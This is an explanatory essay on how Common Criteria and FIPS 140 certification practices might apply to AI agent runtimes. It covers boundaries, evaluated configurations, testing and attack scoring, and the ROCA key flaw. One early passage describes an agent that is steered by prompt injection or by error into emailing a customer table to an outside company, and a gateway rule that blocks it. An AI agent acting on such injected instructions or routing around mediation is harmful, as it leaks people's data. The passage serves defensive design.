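# Certifying AI agent runtimes: lessons from Common Criteria and FIPS 140

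## Agent runtimes and the two certification regimes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as querying a database, running code or sending a message. The model itself only produces text, some of which is requests to use tools. The agent runtime is the software that carries out those requests. It isolates the code that the agent runs, passes the agent's requests to outside systems, holds the passwords and keys, and keeps the log.

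In security certification, a vendor submits a product, an independent laboratory examines it against published requirements, and a government-backed body issues a public certificate. Two such regimes date from the mid-1990s and have long public records. The Common Criteria (the international standard ISO/IEC 15408) covers almost any IT product, from firewalls to smart cards. FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, sign it and manage the keys. Patel (2026) points out in *SoK* that a government agency cannot practically audit the internals of a firewall it buys, so it relies on certification instead. A company that gives an agent access to its customer database has much the same problem with the agent's runtime.

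### One tool call, from request to log

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an open specification for software that controls agents' actions, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise third-quarter sales and email the report to the leadership team. The model and the code that breaks the task into steps turn this request into a database query followed by an email.

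The agent may write a short script to total the figures. The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files it can read and which network addresses it can reach. When the agent tries to send the email, its request goes to the tool gateway, the component between the agent and every outside system.

By this point the request has changed from prose to a structured record. Errico defines an action by six fields: the tool, the operation, the parameters (here the recipient, subject and body), the identity behind the request, the context of the session and a timestamp. Identity has several layers because the human who asked, the service account, the agent session and the permissions attached to each can all differ. The context contains the user's original words, the agent's earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has already read.

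A policy engine then checks the action and its context against the organisation's rules. It can allow the action, deny it, modify it, send it to a human for approval, or defer it until more information arrives. If the action is allowed, the runtime takes a credential from its store, ideally one that works only for this operation, and makes the call. The mail server sends the message, which nobody can recall. Finally, the runtime writes a receipt linking the action, context, decision and outcome. Errico recommends that each entry in the session record contain a cryptographic hash of the previous entry, so that if anyone later alters the record, the hashes no longer match.

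Errico also describes the same task going wrong. The user asks for a sales summary for the leadership, but the agent queries the customer table and then tries to send a message headed "Customer Data" to an address at another company. Hidden instructions in a document could have caused this (an attack called prompt injection), or the model could have made a mistake. The agent has permission to read the database and to send email, and only the sequence is a breach. A rule that blocks outside email once a session has touched personal data stops the message in either case. The rule works only under complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the component that decides whether to allow it. If the agent can reach the mail server by another route, it can bypass the rule.

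Errico concludes that the model cannot serve as a security boundary because the same input may produce different outputs, nobody can reliably inspect the reasoning in between, and the model reads text that attackers have written. The runtime is more conventional, closer to a firewall, and a laboratory could test most of it. But Errico also wants the runtime to estimate how far each action has drifted from the original request, and that estimate is much harder to test than a rule about email domains.

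### How a Common Criteria evaluation runs

The vendor first writes a Security Target, which defines the part of the product to be examined (the target of evaluation) and states what the vendor claims about it. The laboratory examines only those claims. The vendor also chooses and pays the laboratory, which must be accredited.

Evaluators at the laboratory follow the vendor's manuals to install the product in its evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings to which the certificate will apply. They run the prescribed tests, look for vulnerabilities and record evidence for every verdict. A companion standard, the Common Evaluation Methodology, breaks each assurance requirement into work units that the evaluator must check and document.

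The laboratory sends its technical report to the national scheme, the body that oversees evaluations in that country, and the scheme's validators review the work. If they are satisfied, the scheme issues the certificate and publishes it with the Security Target and a certification report. Patel notes that the laboratory's technical report stays private, so outsiders never read the fullest account of what the evaluators did.

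A Common Criteria certificate is very specific. For example, sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a public database with almost 7,000 certificate records, has an entry for Junos OS 24.2R2 for the EX4400, which is one release of Juniper's network operating system on one line of switches. Its US certificate runs from 1 June 2026 to 1 June 2028.

Instead of writing its own claims, a vendor can have its Security Target adopt a Protection Profile, which is a shared set of requirements for a category of products. Anyone may propose a profile. Anderson (2008), in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, counted 26 for smart cards and found another for the transponders that record when a household bin was last emptied.

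The Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) grades how rigorously a product was examined. EAL1 requires only functional testing, while EAL7 requires thorough testing and a formally verified design. The grade is easy to misread as a security rating. Anderson compared three profiles that all called for EAL4 with additions. The one for cash dispensers omitted many problems that were well known at the time, while the one for German health workers' cards covered physical tampering and power analysis in detail. A buyer who looked only at the EAL would have missed this difference. The US scheme has since replaced EALs with exact conformance, under which every product in a category must meet the same profile, without additions or omissions.

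The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a treaty-like agreement, governs which certificates are recognized abroad. It had 36 participants by August 2025, according to Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Some issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. According to the portal's *Certified Products*, recognition extends to EAL2, or to EAL4 if the product follows a collaborative profile developed by an international technical community. A product certified at a higher level without such a profile is recognized abroad only at EAL2. The evaluation company atsec reports in *One year of EUCC* that national schemes in the European Union have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, and that a single union-wide scheme called EUCC has replaced them.

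### How FIPS 140 validation runs

FIPS 140 has a much narrower scope than Common Criteria and gives the vendor less freedom over what to claim, because the same standard applies to every module. The vendor still defines the module's boundary by identifying the hardware, software, firmware and interfaces that make it up, and validation covers only what is inside that boundary, as Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?* explains.

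The current version, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) from the US standards agency NIST, sets four security levels across eleven areas, including physical security, authentication, self-tests and key handling. Level 1 requires approved algorithms but no physical protection. Level 2 adds evidence of tampering and role-based access, Level 3 adds resistance to tampering and checks on individual identity, and Level 4 is the strictest. Higher levels require more of the module itself, unlike higher EALs, which require a more thorough evaluation.

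One international standard now sets out the detailed requirements, and another sets out the tests. The structure of the test standard is relevant to any future regime for runtimes. It restates each requirement as an assertion that must be true of the module. Under each assertion, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply, then what the tester must do. This leaves the laboratory fairly little room to decide what counts as a test.

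The *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) sets out the sequence of steps. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote the manual and jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which issues the certificates.

1. The vendor contracts with an accredited laboratory and hands over the documentation and the module, or prepares the module for testing on its own premises.
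2. The module's algorithms go through a separate programme, which runs each one and compares the output with known answers. The source of random numbers needs its own validation too.
3. The laboratory tests the module as a whole. If it finds a fault, the vendor corrects it and resubmits.
4. The laboratory sends its report to the CMVP, where the submission joins a queue that can grow long.
5. CMVP reviewers read the report and return comments. The laboratory answers them, after further testing if necessary, and the exchange goes on until the reviewers have no more objections.
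6. The CMVP assigns a certificate number and adds the module to its public database, with the version and the configuration that the laboratory tested.

According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, the laboratory's submission includes a signed letter recommending validation, and for some kinds of submission NIST must receive a fee before the process continues. The government then decides whether to accept the laboratory's recommendation, much as in the Common Criteria. NIST warns in the standard itself that conformance is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure, and the operator remains responsible for judging whether the protection is good enough.

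### From the Orange Book to the present regimes

The Common Criteria descends from the Orange Book, which the US National Computer Security Center used to evaluate products from 1985 to 2000. Its classes ran from C1, which Anderson equates with no protection, up to A1, which required formal proof. Class B3 already required complete mediation, meaning that the trusted core of the system had to be minimal, resist tampering and handle every access request. Government staff evaluated products at taxpayers' expense, but the work could take two or three years, and approved products were usually one or two generations behind the market. Canada wrote its own criteria, and several European countries developed a shared set called ITSEC, under which licensed laboratories did most of the work and the vendor paid. When the governments merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, largely in 1994 and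 1995, they adopted the European model, including vendor payment. FIPS 140 developed separately. Its first version appeared in 1994, and new versions followed in 2001 and 2019. The CMVP was set up in July 1995 because each government office had been assessing encryption products by itself, without common requirements.

### Who requires the certificates

US federal agencies must use validated modules wherever they specify encryption. In its published answers to questions about the programme, NIST says that data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as plaintext. Canada's government recommends validated modules to its departments. The US rule also applies to private firms that work for the Pentagon. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Allison warned these firms that certificates under the 2001 version of the standard would become "historical" on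 21 September 2026, which rules the modules out of new federal purchases. Allison added that historical certificates would weaken the firms' position in security audits.

The strongest American demand for Common Criteria certification comes from national security systems. Their purchasers need products certified against profiles from the National Information Assurance Partnership, the body that runs the US scheme. According to Patel, this leads some vendors to choose a profile because it opens a market, before anyone has compared its requirements with the product. The laboratory then discovers that a mandatory feature is missing.

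Interest seems much weaker where no rule requires buyers to choose certified products. Anderson could recall only one major firm, Oracle, that used evaluations in its general marketing. Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, and its cyber security agency cited limited demand from the UK market and from developers as one reason. Two cases do not prove much, but they suggest that few vendors would apply for an agent runtime certificate unless a large purchaser or a regulator backed it.

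A buyer or regulator would have to know what a certificate on an agent runtime should allow it to conclude. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page advises against using a certificate as the only basis for judging risk, and that advice would surely apply to agent runtimes too. Still, an agency that bought a certified runtime for the sales task would expect some assurance from the certificate, perhaps that the block on outside email holds even when the model has been fooled, or that the copy on its own servers is the one the laboratory tested. Certification doesn't automatically guarantee either.

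## What a certificate covers: the boundary and the evaluated configuration

Both of those expectations depend on what the laboratory examined. The vendor decides most of that before testing starts, when it defines the boundary in its Security Target and lists the conditions under which its claims hold. A product can pass an honest evaluation even if few of its buyers use it within that boundary and under those conditions.

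### How a claim becomes narrow

Patel, who evaluated network and server products at an accredited US laboratory, describes vendors drawing the boundary too wide or too narrow. If it is too wide, the vendor promises evidence about components it doesn't control, such as another company's library, and the evaluation stalls because nobody can produce that evidence. If it is too narrow, the certificate leaves out the parts customers rely on, and buyers rarely check what it covers.

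Delegation is harder to spot. A vendor can state in the Security Target that the customer's own directory service will handle logins. Authentication then becomes an assumption about the environment, so the laboratory has no authentication to test. Each delegation may be sensible by itself, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. The vendor of an agent runtime could leave the credential store to a cloud provider and the approval step to the customer's ticketing system, and still get a certificate for the rest.

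The boundary can also change after work has begun. Patel cites one published Security Target whose vendor expanded the boundary in response to the certifier's observations. In another, for Red Hat's JBoss server software, one revision removed requirements and a later one added components. This usually happens because marketing staff want to certify as much as possible, or a consultant looks for the smallest claim that will pass, before anyone has asked whether the company can produce evidence for everything inside the boundary.

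A vendor can also keep a component inside the boundary and narrow the claim by making assumptions about the people and networks around it. Windows 2000 is the most disputed example.

### Windows 2000 at EAL4

Windows 2000 received a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 in October 2002. According to Anderson's *System Evaluation and Assurance*, this was the highest level that commercial products commonly reached. The certificate cost Microsoft many millions of dollars, according to a report on the Information Security News mailing list. In its announcement, Microsoft (2002) wrote that the laboratory "conducts rigorous and exhaustive testing at the source-code level".

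Microsoft's *Windows 2000 Security Target* (2002) made more modest claims, covering three editions of the system, each with Service Pack 3 and one further fix, on eight named models of Compaq and Dell computers. The boundary included the central account directory and the encryption of files and network traffic. It excluded e-mail services, web applications, firewall functions and the service that issues digital certificates. Microsoft also assumed that authorised users would cooperate in a benign environment and that administrators would be neither careless nor hostile. It further assumed that every other system Windows communicated with would be under the same management and security policy, so a company that connected one of these machines to the internet broke a condition of the certificate.

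Jonathan Shapiro, who worked on operating-system security at Johns Hopkins University, thought the Windows EAL4 certificate was close to worthless. His *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* argues that an assurance level means nothing until the reader knows the requirements behind it. A program that always paints the screen red could earn EAL4 for doing so reliably, but it would be no use to someone who needs a black screen.

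Microsoft had chosen the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued in 1999. The profile was written for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" facing inadvertent or casual attempts to break in, and it does not cover determined, well-funded attackers. Shapiro concluded that buyers should keep the machine off the internet, run no e-mail, install only software whose developer they trust completely, and expect no protection if an employee turns against them.

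Shapiro also criticised EAL4 itself, comparing it to an audit in which the accountant checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the figures. In his view, Microsoft had spent millions to show, with reasonable confidence, that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements. He conceded that nobody had standardised a more complete profile for operating systems, and he thought commercial Unix-like systems were no better, though harder to penetrate.

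Shapiro was wrong that EAL4 requires no look at the software. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, pointed out that evaluators must examine a sample of the source code. They choose the sample size and keep sampling if the first batch worries them. Shapiro's phrase "essentially none of the code" may still be fair for a sample from Windows 2000, which one estimate quoted by Jarvis put at 60 million lines. Microsoft's word "exhaustive" looks at least as wrong as Shapiro's claim.

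Shapiro's reading of the profile is better supported. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) also expected buyers to use the system in "a relatively benign environment", by which it meant that all the information on the system is equally sensitive and every user is authorised for that level. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), users "are not expected to be trustworthy" and may try to bypass the controls. This is hard to reconcile with the Security Target's assumption that users cooperate, and it makes Shapiro's warning about hostile employees look overstated. His warning about the internet still applies, because NIAP too assumed that the whole network followed the same rules under one management.

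One correspondent objected that the profile itself refers to a "moderate level of risk". Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, called the word "moderate" "very unfortunate" and attributed it to grade inflation. He thought the Common Criteria community modestly exaggerated what each level achieved because it feared that people would think assurance impossibly difficult.

Microsoft had widened the boundary to include the hardware, which also effectively removed one requirement from the evaluation. The profile required the operating system to check that the machine underneath it worked correctly. Microsoft and the laboratory argued that, with the hardware inside the boundary, nothing was left underneath to check. After considerable discussion, NIAP agreed and counted the requirement as satisfied.

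The Windows 2000 evaluators ran the full automated test suite on five configurations, including a networked server and a domain controller, the machine that manages a network's accounts. Anderson wrote in *System Evaluation and Assurance* that evaluations of Windows and Linux typically covered a workstation with no network connection or removable media. That description suits the older Windows NT better, because its Orange Book rating applied only to diskless workstations. The Windows 2000 claim was narrow mainly because of the excluded services and the assumptions.

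### An operating system stripped down to pass

*The Importance of the “Evaluated Configuration” in Common Criteria Evaluations*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, explains why a rational vendor would go even narrower. Its author, who signs as Jeff, imagines selling an operating system called JeffOS to governments that insist on a certificate. Jeff sees the certificate as a cost of doing business and wants to get it cheaply. Jeff would therefore look for the country with the easiest process and a laboratory willing to work at a fixed price, since that laboratory would be less likely to add new demands.

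Evaluating less of the product saves money too, because each extra component needs its own evidence and might need an expensive redesign. Jeff therefore submits only the JeffOS kernel, the core of the operating system, to the laboratory with the bare minimum of drivers and utilities, and without graphics or complicated network protocols. As long as some of JeffOS passes, Jeff gets a certificate and can advertise it.

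If the evaluated versions of Red Hat and SUSE Linux leave out DNS, the service that turns internet names into addresses, Jeff has no competitive reason to include it either. Customers then have to assess the missing parts themselves, whichever supplier they choose.

JeffOS is fictional, but the author had worked as an evaluator and recalls that every vendor at some point asked for the minimum changes needed to pass. The post's solution is to make the evaluated configuration a selling point. Suppose JeffOS came with an evaluated web server, database and DNS, while Red Hat offered only a kernel, a shell and basic networking. A customer setting up a web server would presumably prefer JeffOS. Microsoft competed with both Linux companies, so it had some interest in this argument. The argument also depends on customers comparing configurations, but Patel writes that buyers rarely open the documents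 describing them.

### Why buyers seldom run the evaluated configuration

Even with a wide boundary, a certificate only helps a buyer whose copy of the product is configured like the one the laboratory tested. To reproduce that configuration, an administrator has to follow the vendor's guidance, and Patel describes how this can go wrong even during the evaluation. When the evaluator works through the manual on a new device, steps may be missing or out of order, or may refer to a menu that the vendor renamed two versions ago. Sometimes the only fix is a factory reset. The evaluator has the Security Target and the test plan to help. An administrator relying on web searches during a short maintenance window is much less likely to reach the evaluated configuration.

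A product may not stay in its evaluated configuration after a restart. Real hardware sometimes loses settings when it reboots, so in the standard tests the evaluator changes a setting, restarts the device and checks whether the setting is still in force. If the manual omits the step that saves the setting, the first reboot takes the product out of its evaluated configuration, and the administrator has no reason to notice because everything keeps working.

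Many administrators never put a product into its certified mode. This mode is more restrictive than ordinary use, so vendors describe it in a separate Common Criteria supplement. For example, Microsoft's *Chapter 1. Introduction* (2002) opens an administrator's manual for the evaluated configuration of Windows 2000. Science Applications International Corporation, whose laboratory did the evaluation, prepared the manual for Microsoft. People generally configure a product from the manual they already know. According to Patel, they can run a certified product for years without learning that a supplement exists.

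This account rests largely on one evaluator's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and Patel gives no figures for how often any of it happens. It is still plausible, because the people who write guidance often work from specifications without the device at hand, and companies don't test manuals the way they test code.

Patel's preferred remedy is a command that reports whether the device is currently in its evaluated configuration. Some vendors already ship tools that do this, and cryptographic modules have had indicators for their approved mode for years. The command would also show when a device has drifted from its evaluated configuration after certification.

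### The same narrowing at the FIPS module boundary

The boundary around a FIPS 140 module can leave out just as much. Anderson's example in *System Evaluation and Assurance* is the IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor that the US government evaluated to its highest standard of physical tamper-resistance. Attackers broke it easily because they also examined the programs running on it, which the evaluation did not cover.

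An agent runtime could have the same weakness. Suppose it uses a validated module to encrypt its stored credentials. The certificate covers the encryption but not the gateway that decides when to release a credential and for what purpose. In the sales task, the module could work correctly while the runtime mailed the customer table to another company.

A single algorithm can also lack coverage. NIAP requires a NIST validation certificate for every algorithm that a vendor claims in a Common Criteria evaluation, wherever NIST runs a programme for it. Patel reports certificates that covered the right library but not the mode or key size the vendor claimed. Others applied to a different processor or predated a patch in the version on sale. The vendor has usually taken the library from someone else and claims what the library supports without checking what its own product uses. Laboratory testing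 cannot replace the missing certificate, so the evaluation stops.

### Exact conformance

The US scheme eventually took most of the drafting away from vendors. *Exact Conformance* (Arnold, 2013) proposed rules for this and recommended adding them to the Common Criteria. The first official addendum followed in 2017, and the international board that maintains the standard later issued a revised text, *CC and CEM addenda* (CCDB, 2021). Under the older kinds of conformance, a vendor could add requirements to those in a Protection Profile or, if the profile allowed it, meet them in an equivalent way. Exact conformance lets the vendor take requirements only from the profile, without altering them.

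CCDB gives a practical reason. The technical community behind a profile has agreed on certain requirements and how to test them, but may not have agreed on anything else. If a vendor added its own claim, the laboratory would have no settled way to check it.

Two products certified under the same profile can meet different requirements, so the usual summary, "no more and no less", is slightly too strong. A profile can include optional requirements, some of which become compulsory if the product has the relevant feature. It can also offer choices that bring further requirements. For example, a vendor may have to protect a communication channel with IPsec, SSH, TLS or HTTPS, and if it picks IPsec it must then meet a separate set of IPsec requirements. To get a product onto NSA's *CSfC Components List*, which covers commercial products for protecting classified information, vendors in some categories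 must make particular selections that the ordinary US list leaves open.

This fixed the worst part of the JeffOS problem, because a vendor can no longer limit its claim to whatever it finds easy. If the profile requires DNS, then JeffOS, Red Hat and SUSE must all submit it for evaluation, and the laboratory runs the same prescribed tests on each. Buyers can therefore compare products within a category with much more confidence.

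Vendors could still leave out profiles that applied to other parts of the same product. In February 2025 NIAP changed its acceptance rules so that the profile must cover a product's core functionality, which it defines as "the primary purpose for which a product is marketed". *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, from the laboratory atsec, warns vendors to expect questions if, for example, their product has wireless networking and they haven't claimed the module for wireless clients.

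The reform also ruled out the remedy in Microsoft's blog post. A vendor that wants to stand out can't add its web server or database to the evaluated claims unless the profile authors have provided for it.

The larger loss under exact conformance was the choice of depth. Under the EALs, a vendor could pay for a more thorough examination of the same product. *NIAP’s Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through certification, likens the general assurance requirements in most of the early US profiles to those of EAL1. Corsec adds that the profiles give more specific instructions for checking each security function. In effect, buyers gave up EAL4's code sampling for a fixed list of tests.

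How much they lost is arguable. Route Fifty's *Under attack* printed a breakdown of 186 US-validated products from before the reform. Only five had gone beyond EAL4, so hardly any vendor was paying for a very deep evaluation. But 86 were at EAL3 or EAL4, and the reform eliminated those levels too. Shapiro told Route Fifty that everything from EAL1 to EAL5 was "not good enough for commercial or military use". If he was right, the loss was small.

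NIAP also withdrew its profile for separation kernels in high-risk settings, where it had once required the deepest evaluation. A separation kernel is a very small operating-system core that isolates programs from one another, much as a sandbox isolates an agent's code. NIAP cited cost, complexity, scalability and the difficulty of maintaining assurance once vendors applied the profile to complex commodity platforms.

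### Products that fit no profile

A product without a suitable profile ordinarily cannot enter a scheme that accepts only exact conformance. This matters most for sales to US national security systems, where compliance with NIAP's requirements is compulsory (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025). *US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) puts the scheme at over 250 products in more than 1,000 configurations. That can only be a small fraction of the software on sale.

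According to the *Protection Profile for Retransmission Device*, some specialised applications may not have their own module yet, and their developers should treat the general requirements as objectives. Other products don't fit a profile because of their architecture. Patel describes vendors trying to conform to a profile for self-contained appliances when their software depends on a host platform, a mismatch that rewording the Security Target can't fix. Agent runtimes may well have this problem, since they usually depend on a host operating system and often on cloud services and another company's model.

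Cloud services fitted Common Criteria badly for a different reason: the vendor operates the only deployment, so the customer has no evaluated configuration to set up. NIAP has begun to accept them, but only under profiles that can apply in the cloud. Corsec's *Common Criteria Evaluations for Cloud-Based SaaS Products* lists additional requirements on remote testing, mutual authentication and the evaluated configuration, and others tied to FedRAMP, the US government's separate authorisation programme for cloud services.

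## How products are examined, and how certified products have fared

After the vendor finalizes its claims about the product, the laboratory reads the vendor's documents, tests the security functions and looks for weaknesses an attacker could use. Researchers have broken several certified products and compared thousands of certificates with public vulnerability records, so outsiders can judge some of the results.

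### Checking the documents

The main technical document is the functional specification, which describes the interfaces to the product's security functions. It must be precise enough for an evaluator to check each interface against the Security Target. Patel describes vendors who assemble it from datasheets, which explain what a product is for but not what its interfaces do. Vendors also have to identify the build they delivered. If they can't show that the version number they give matches the firmware in the laboratory, the certificate may name software that nobody tested.

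For the more demanding grades, evaluators may also visit the developer's premises. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) includes a sample checklist for these visits. In the sample, the evaluators decide that the fence is strong and high enough, record an emergency exit missing from the vendor's documents, and ask whether a developer must log in to read or change a source file. Such checks make it harder to tamper with the product before it ships, but they reveal little about the quality of the code.

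Faulty documents rarely sink an evaluation. The laboratory sends them back, the vendor revises them, and this continues until they pass.

### Running the prescribed tests

US Protection Profiles come with published test steps for each requirement. To test TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, the evaluator offers the device cipher suites (named sets of encryption algorithms) one at a time and records which it accepts. In one of Patel's examples, a Security Target lists twelve cipher suites, but the evaluator finds that the device accepts only nine. In another, a device accepts an old protocol version that its vendor claims it rejects.

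These false claims are usually mistakes. Vendors copy a Security Target from an earlier product, or write it from a specification sheet instead of the build they send to the laboratory. Sometimes the feature exists, but following the vendor's instructions for the evaluated configuration turns it off. The laboratory then stops testing the affected requirements while the vendor amends its claims, and the scheme has to review them again. Because the test steps are public, a vendor could catch most of these mistakes by running the tests on its own build first.

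This method works well for anything an evaluator can list and try item by item. It covers less when the device has to start a connection itself. When the device acts as a server, the evaluator can connect from a laboratory computer that has all the testing tools, but when it acts as a client, the evaluator depends on whatever control the product offers over its outgoing connections, which may be very little. Patel sometimes had to copy the test tools onto the device and run them there. An agent runtime would be awkward to test because it spends much of its time as a client of mail servers, databases and other outside systems.

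Failure states are also hard to test. A profile may require a device to refuse to start after a failed self-test, or to detect when its source of random numbers degrades. An evaluator often can't cause either fault from outside, so the vendor supplies a special build or a debugging hook that triggers it. The laboratory then tests a product slightly different from the one on sale.

The prescribed steps also test requirements one at a time. A device may pass its tests for resuming an earlier session and for checking whether a certificate has been revoked, but no step tests the two together. This would be a serious gap for an agent runtime, because the breach in the sales task came from combining two permitted actions. Buyers can't see this unevenness on the certificate, which shows the same pass for thinly and thoroughly tested requirements.

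Evaluations under the older EALs have a related weakness, because the vendor writes both the test plan and the functional specification that evaluators use to measure the plan's coverage.

### Proving that a refusal was correct

Evaluators spend most of their lab time on negative tests, which attempt something forbidden and check that the product refuses it. They build broken certificate chains, enter wrong passwords and send oversized packets. The product must also refuse for the right reason. If a device rejects a broken chain because of an unrelated error, it may accept the same chain once that error is gone.

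A successful connection is easy to document because a recording of the network traffic shows it. Patel's example of a refusal is a wrong password on SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in remotely. The recording contains encrypted traffic followed by a closed connection, but a crash or a timeout could look much the same. The terminal also doesn't display the password as the evaluator types it, so a reviewer has to rely partly on the evaluator's notes.

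The block on outside email in the sales task would raise the same problem. If the customer table never arrives, the gateway may have stopped it, or the mail server may have been down. Patel recommends that products give a reason for every refusal, in a log line or an error code that the evaluator can capture. This would help a great deal, but the evidence would then depend on the log being accurate.

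Some negative claims are nearly impossible to prove. Profiles require a device to destroy keys it no longer needs, but flash memory spreads writes across the chip to reduce wear, so the software may report that it has erased a key while an old copy survives elsewhere. The vendor must show that no copy remains, even though the hardware was not designed to make this demonstrable.

### Looking for vulnerabilities

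Functional tests check specified behaviour. Vulnerability analysis looks for other ways an attacker could get in, and the Common Criteria grades it from level 1 to level 5. At level 1, evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses and test any that might apply. At level 2, they also think in an unstructured way about general kinds of attack. At level 3, they look closely at parts of the design that worry them, and at levels 4 and 5 they plan a methodical examination of all the design evidence. From level 3 upwards, each level also assumes a stronger attacker than the level below.

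The Common Criteria methodology describes an attack that exploits the delay between checking a permission and using it. A user with access to highly sensitive data starts a background process that reads the data and sends it to the user's screen. The user then logs out and logs back in at a lower security level. If the process is still running, it delivers data that the new session should not receive, even though the original check was correct.

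Evaluations against US profiles generally require only the public search and some penetration testing based on the results. The search depends on knowing what is inside the product. If a device contains an outdated TLS library and the vendor hasn't disclosed it, the evaluators won't know to look up that library's flaws. Under the methodology, evaluators at levels 1 and 2 are also not expected to know specific conference papers or university theses.

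The search also goes out of date. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to repeat it if 30 days or more pass before the final paperwork. The repeat search covers most of the period before certification, but it can't find flaws that become public a month later.

### Scoring an attack

Evaluators describe the strength of the assumed attacker as attack potential, a score based on five factors. The Common Criteria methodology gives these points:

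| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 within a day, 1 within a week, 2 within a fortnight, 4 within a month; each of the next three months adds 3, and each of the two after that adds 2; 19 for anything over half a year |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is impossible |
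| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness and developing the attack, as well as carrying it out. The total then determines which levels of vulnerability analysis a product can still pass if the attack succeeds:

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
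| 14–19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All |

The methodology's worked example is a terminal that users unlock with a number of four to six digits. The system forbids repeated digits and runs such as 7654. In the worst case, the user picks only four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities. Excluding the seven rising and seven falling runs leaves 5,026.

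The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong attempts, but it resets its count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five attempts every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. On average the attacker needs 2,513 attempts, which take about 42 hours.

The attack takes more than a day and less than a week, so elapsed time scores 1. A layman can do it with public knowledge and no special equipment, so expertise, knowledge and equipment each score 0. Nobody controls access to the terminals, so the window of opportunity also scores 0. With a total of 1, the product fails at every level.

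The calculation is exact here because the attack is pure guessing. For most attacks, evaluators must estimate how long the attack would take to discover. According to the methodology, its values are not mathematically proven, and certification authorities may adjust them for particular technologies.

### What "basic" leaves out

A product examined at level 1 or 2 has to withstand attacks that score up to 9 points. An attack that an expert (6 points) can carry out in a day with specialised equipment such as power-analysis tools (4 points) scores 10, so a product can pass even if this attack breaks it. It can also pass if a layman could break it after ten weeks of effort, or if the attack needs a critical secret that one of a few insiders might leak.

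Evaluators may even know about such a weakness. The methodology calls it a residual vulnerability, meaning that only an attacker stronger than the evaluation assumes could exploit it. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security notes that evaluators aren't expected to test whether attackers that strong could exploit a weakness.

Patel points out that the products which seek certification attract the attackers this leaves out. Firewalls for government networks are an example. A buyer who reads that a product underwent penetration testing will probably imagine skilled people attacking it for weeks, but the laboratory may have done little more than search for published flaws. Shallow analysis can also miss cheap attacks, such as one on a certified PIN-entry device that needed only a paperclip and a small hole in the case.

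Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published attacks on three groups of certified cryptographic products, including chips evaluated against the strongest class of attacker, even though products certified at higher levels should fare better.

### ROCA: a secret method for making keys

*ROCA*, a web page by the CRoCS research group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, describes a flaw in how a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated RSA keys. The library was in chips for identity cards, security tokens and computers. According to the group, the flaw had existed since at least 2012 in products certified under FIPS 140-2 and at Common Criteria EAL5 with additions. Patel adds that the vulnerability analysis for such chips had included a claim of resistance to high attack potential.

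An RSA public key is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who recovers the primes can compute the private key. Generating large primes is slow on a small chip, which has to discard many candidates. Infineon's shortcut, "Fast Prime", avoided candidates divisible by any small prime. It did this by choosing each prime so that dividing it by the product of all primes up to 701 left a remainder that was a power of 65,537.

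This left too few possibilities. A properly generated RSA key can leave any of ten remainders when divided by 11, but an Infineon key could leave only 1 or 10. When divided by 37, it could leave only three remainders instead of 36. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, explain how an attacker uses this. Published algorithms can find a secret prime efficiently if the attacker knows its remainder when divided by a number larger than roughly the fourth root of the key. For a 2048-bit key, that number needs about 512 bits. Infineon's product of small primes had about 970 bits, so the attacker could use a smaller divisor with far fewer possible remainders and try them all.

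Breaking a 1024-bit key took under three months on one processor core. A 2048-bit key would take up to about 141 years on one core, but an attacker could split the work across a thousand cores and finish in around seven weeks. Estonia used the chips in 750,000 identity cards that citizens could vote with. The Estonian authorities called large-scale vote fraud inconceivable because, they said, it would cost 80,000 euros per card. Bernstein and Lange thought the true cost was thousands of times lower.

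Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified Fast Prime as part of the library and that the certification found no mathematical weakness. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), from the security company RSA, excuses the evaluators on the grounds that they had to check whether Infineon implemented the function securely, not whether the method itself was sound. This is hard to accept because the analysis assumed the strongest class of attacker, who would exploit a flaw in either the code or the mathematics to get the private key.

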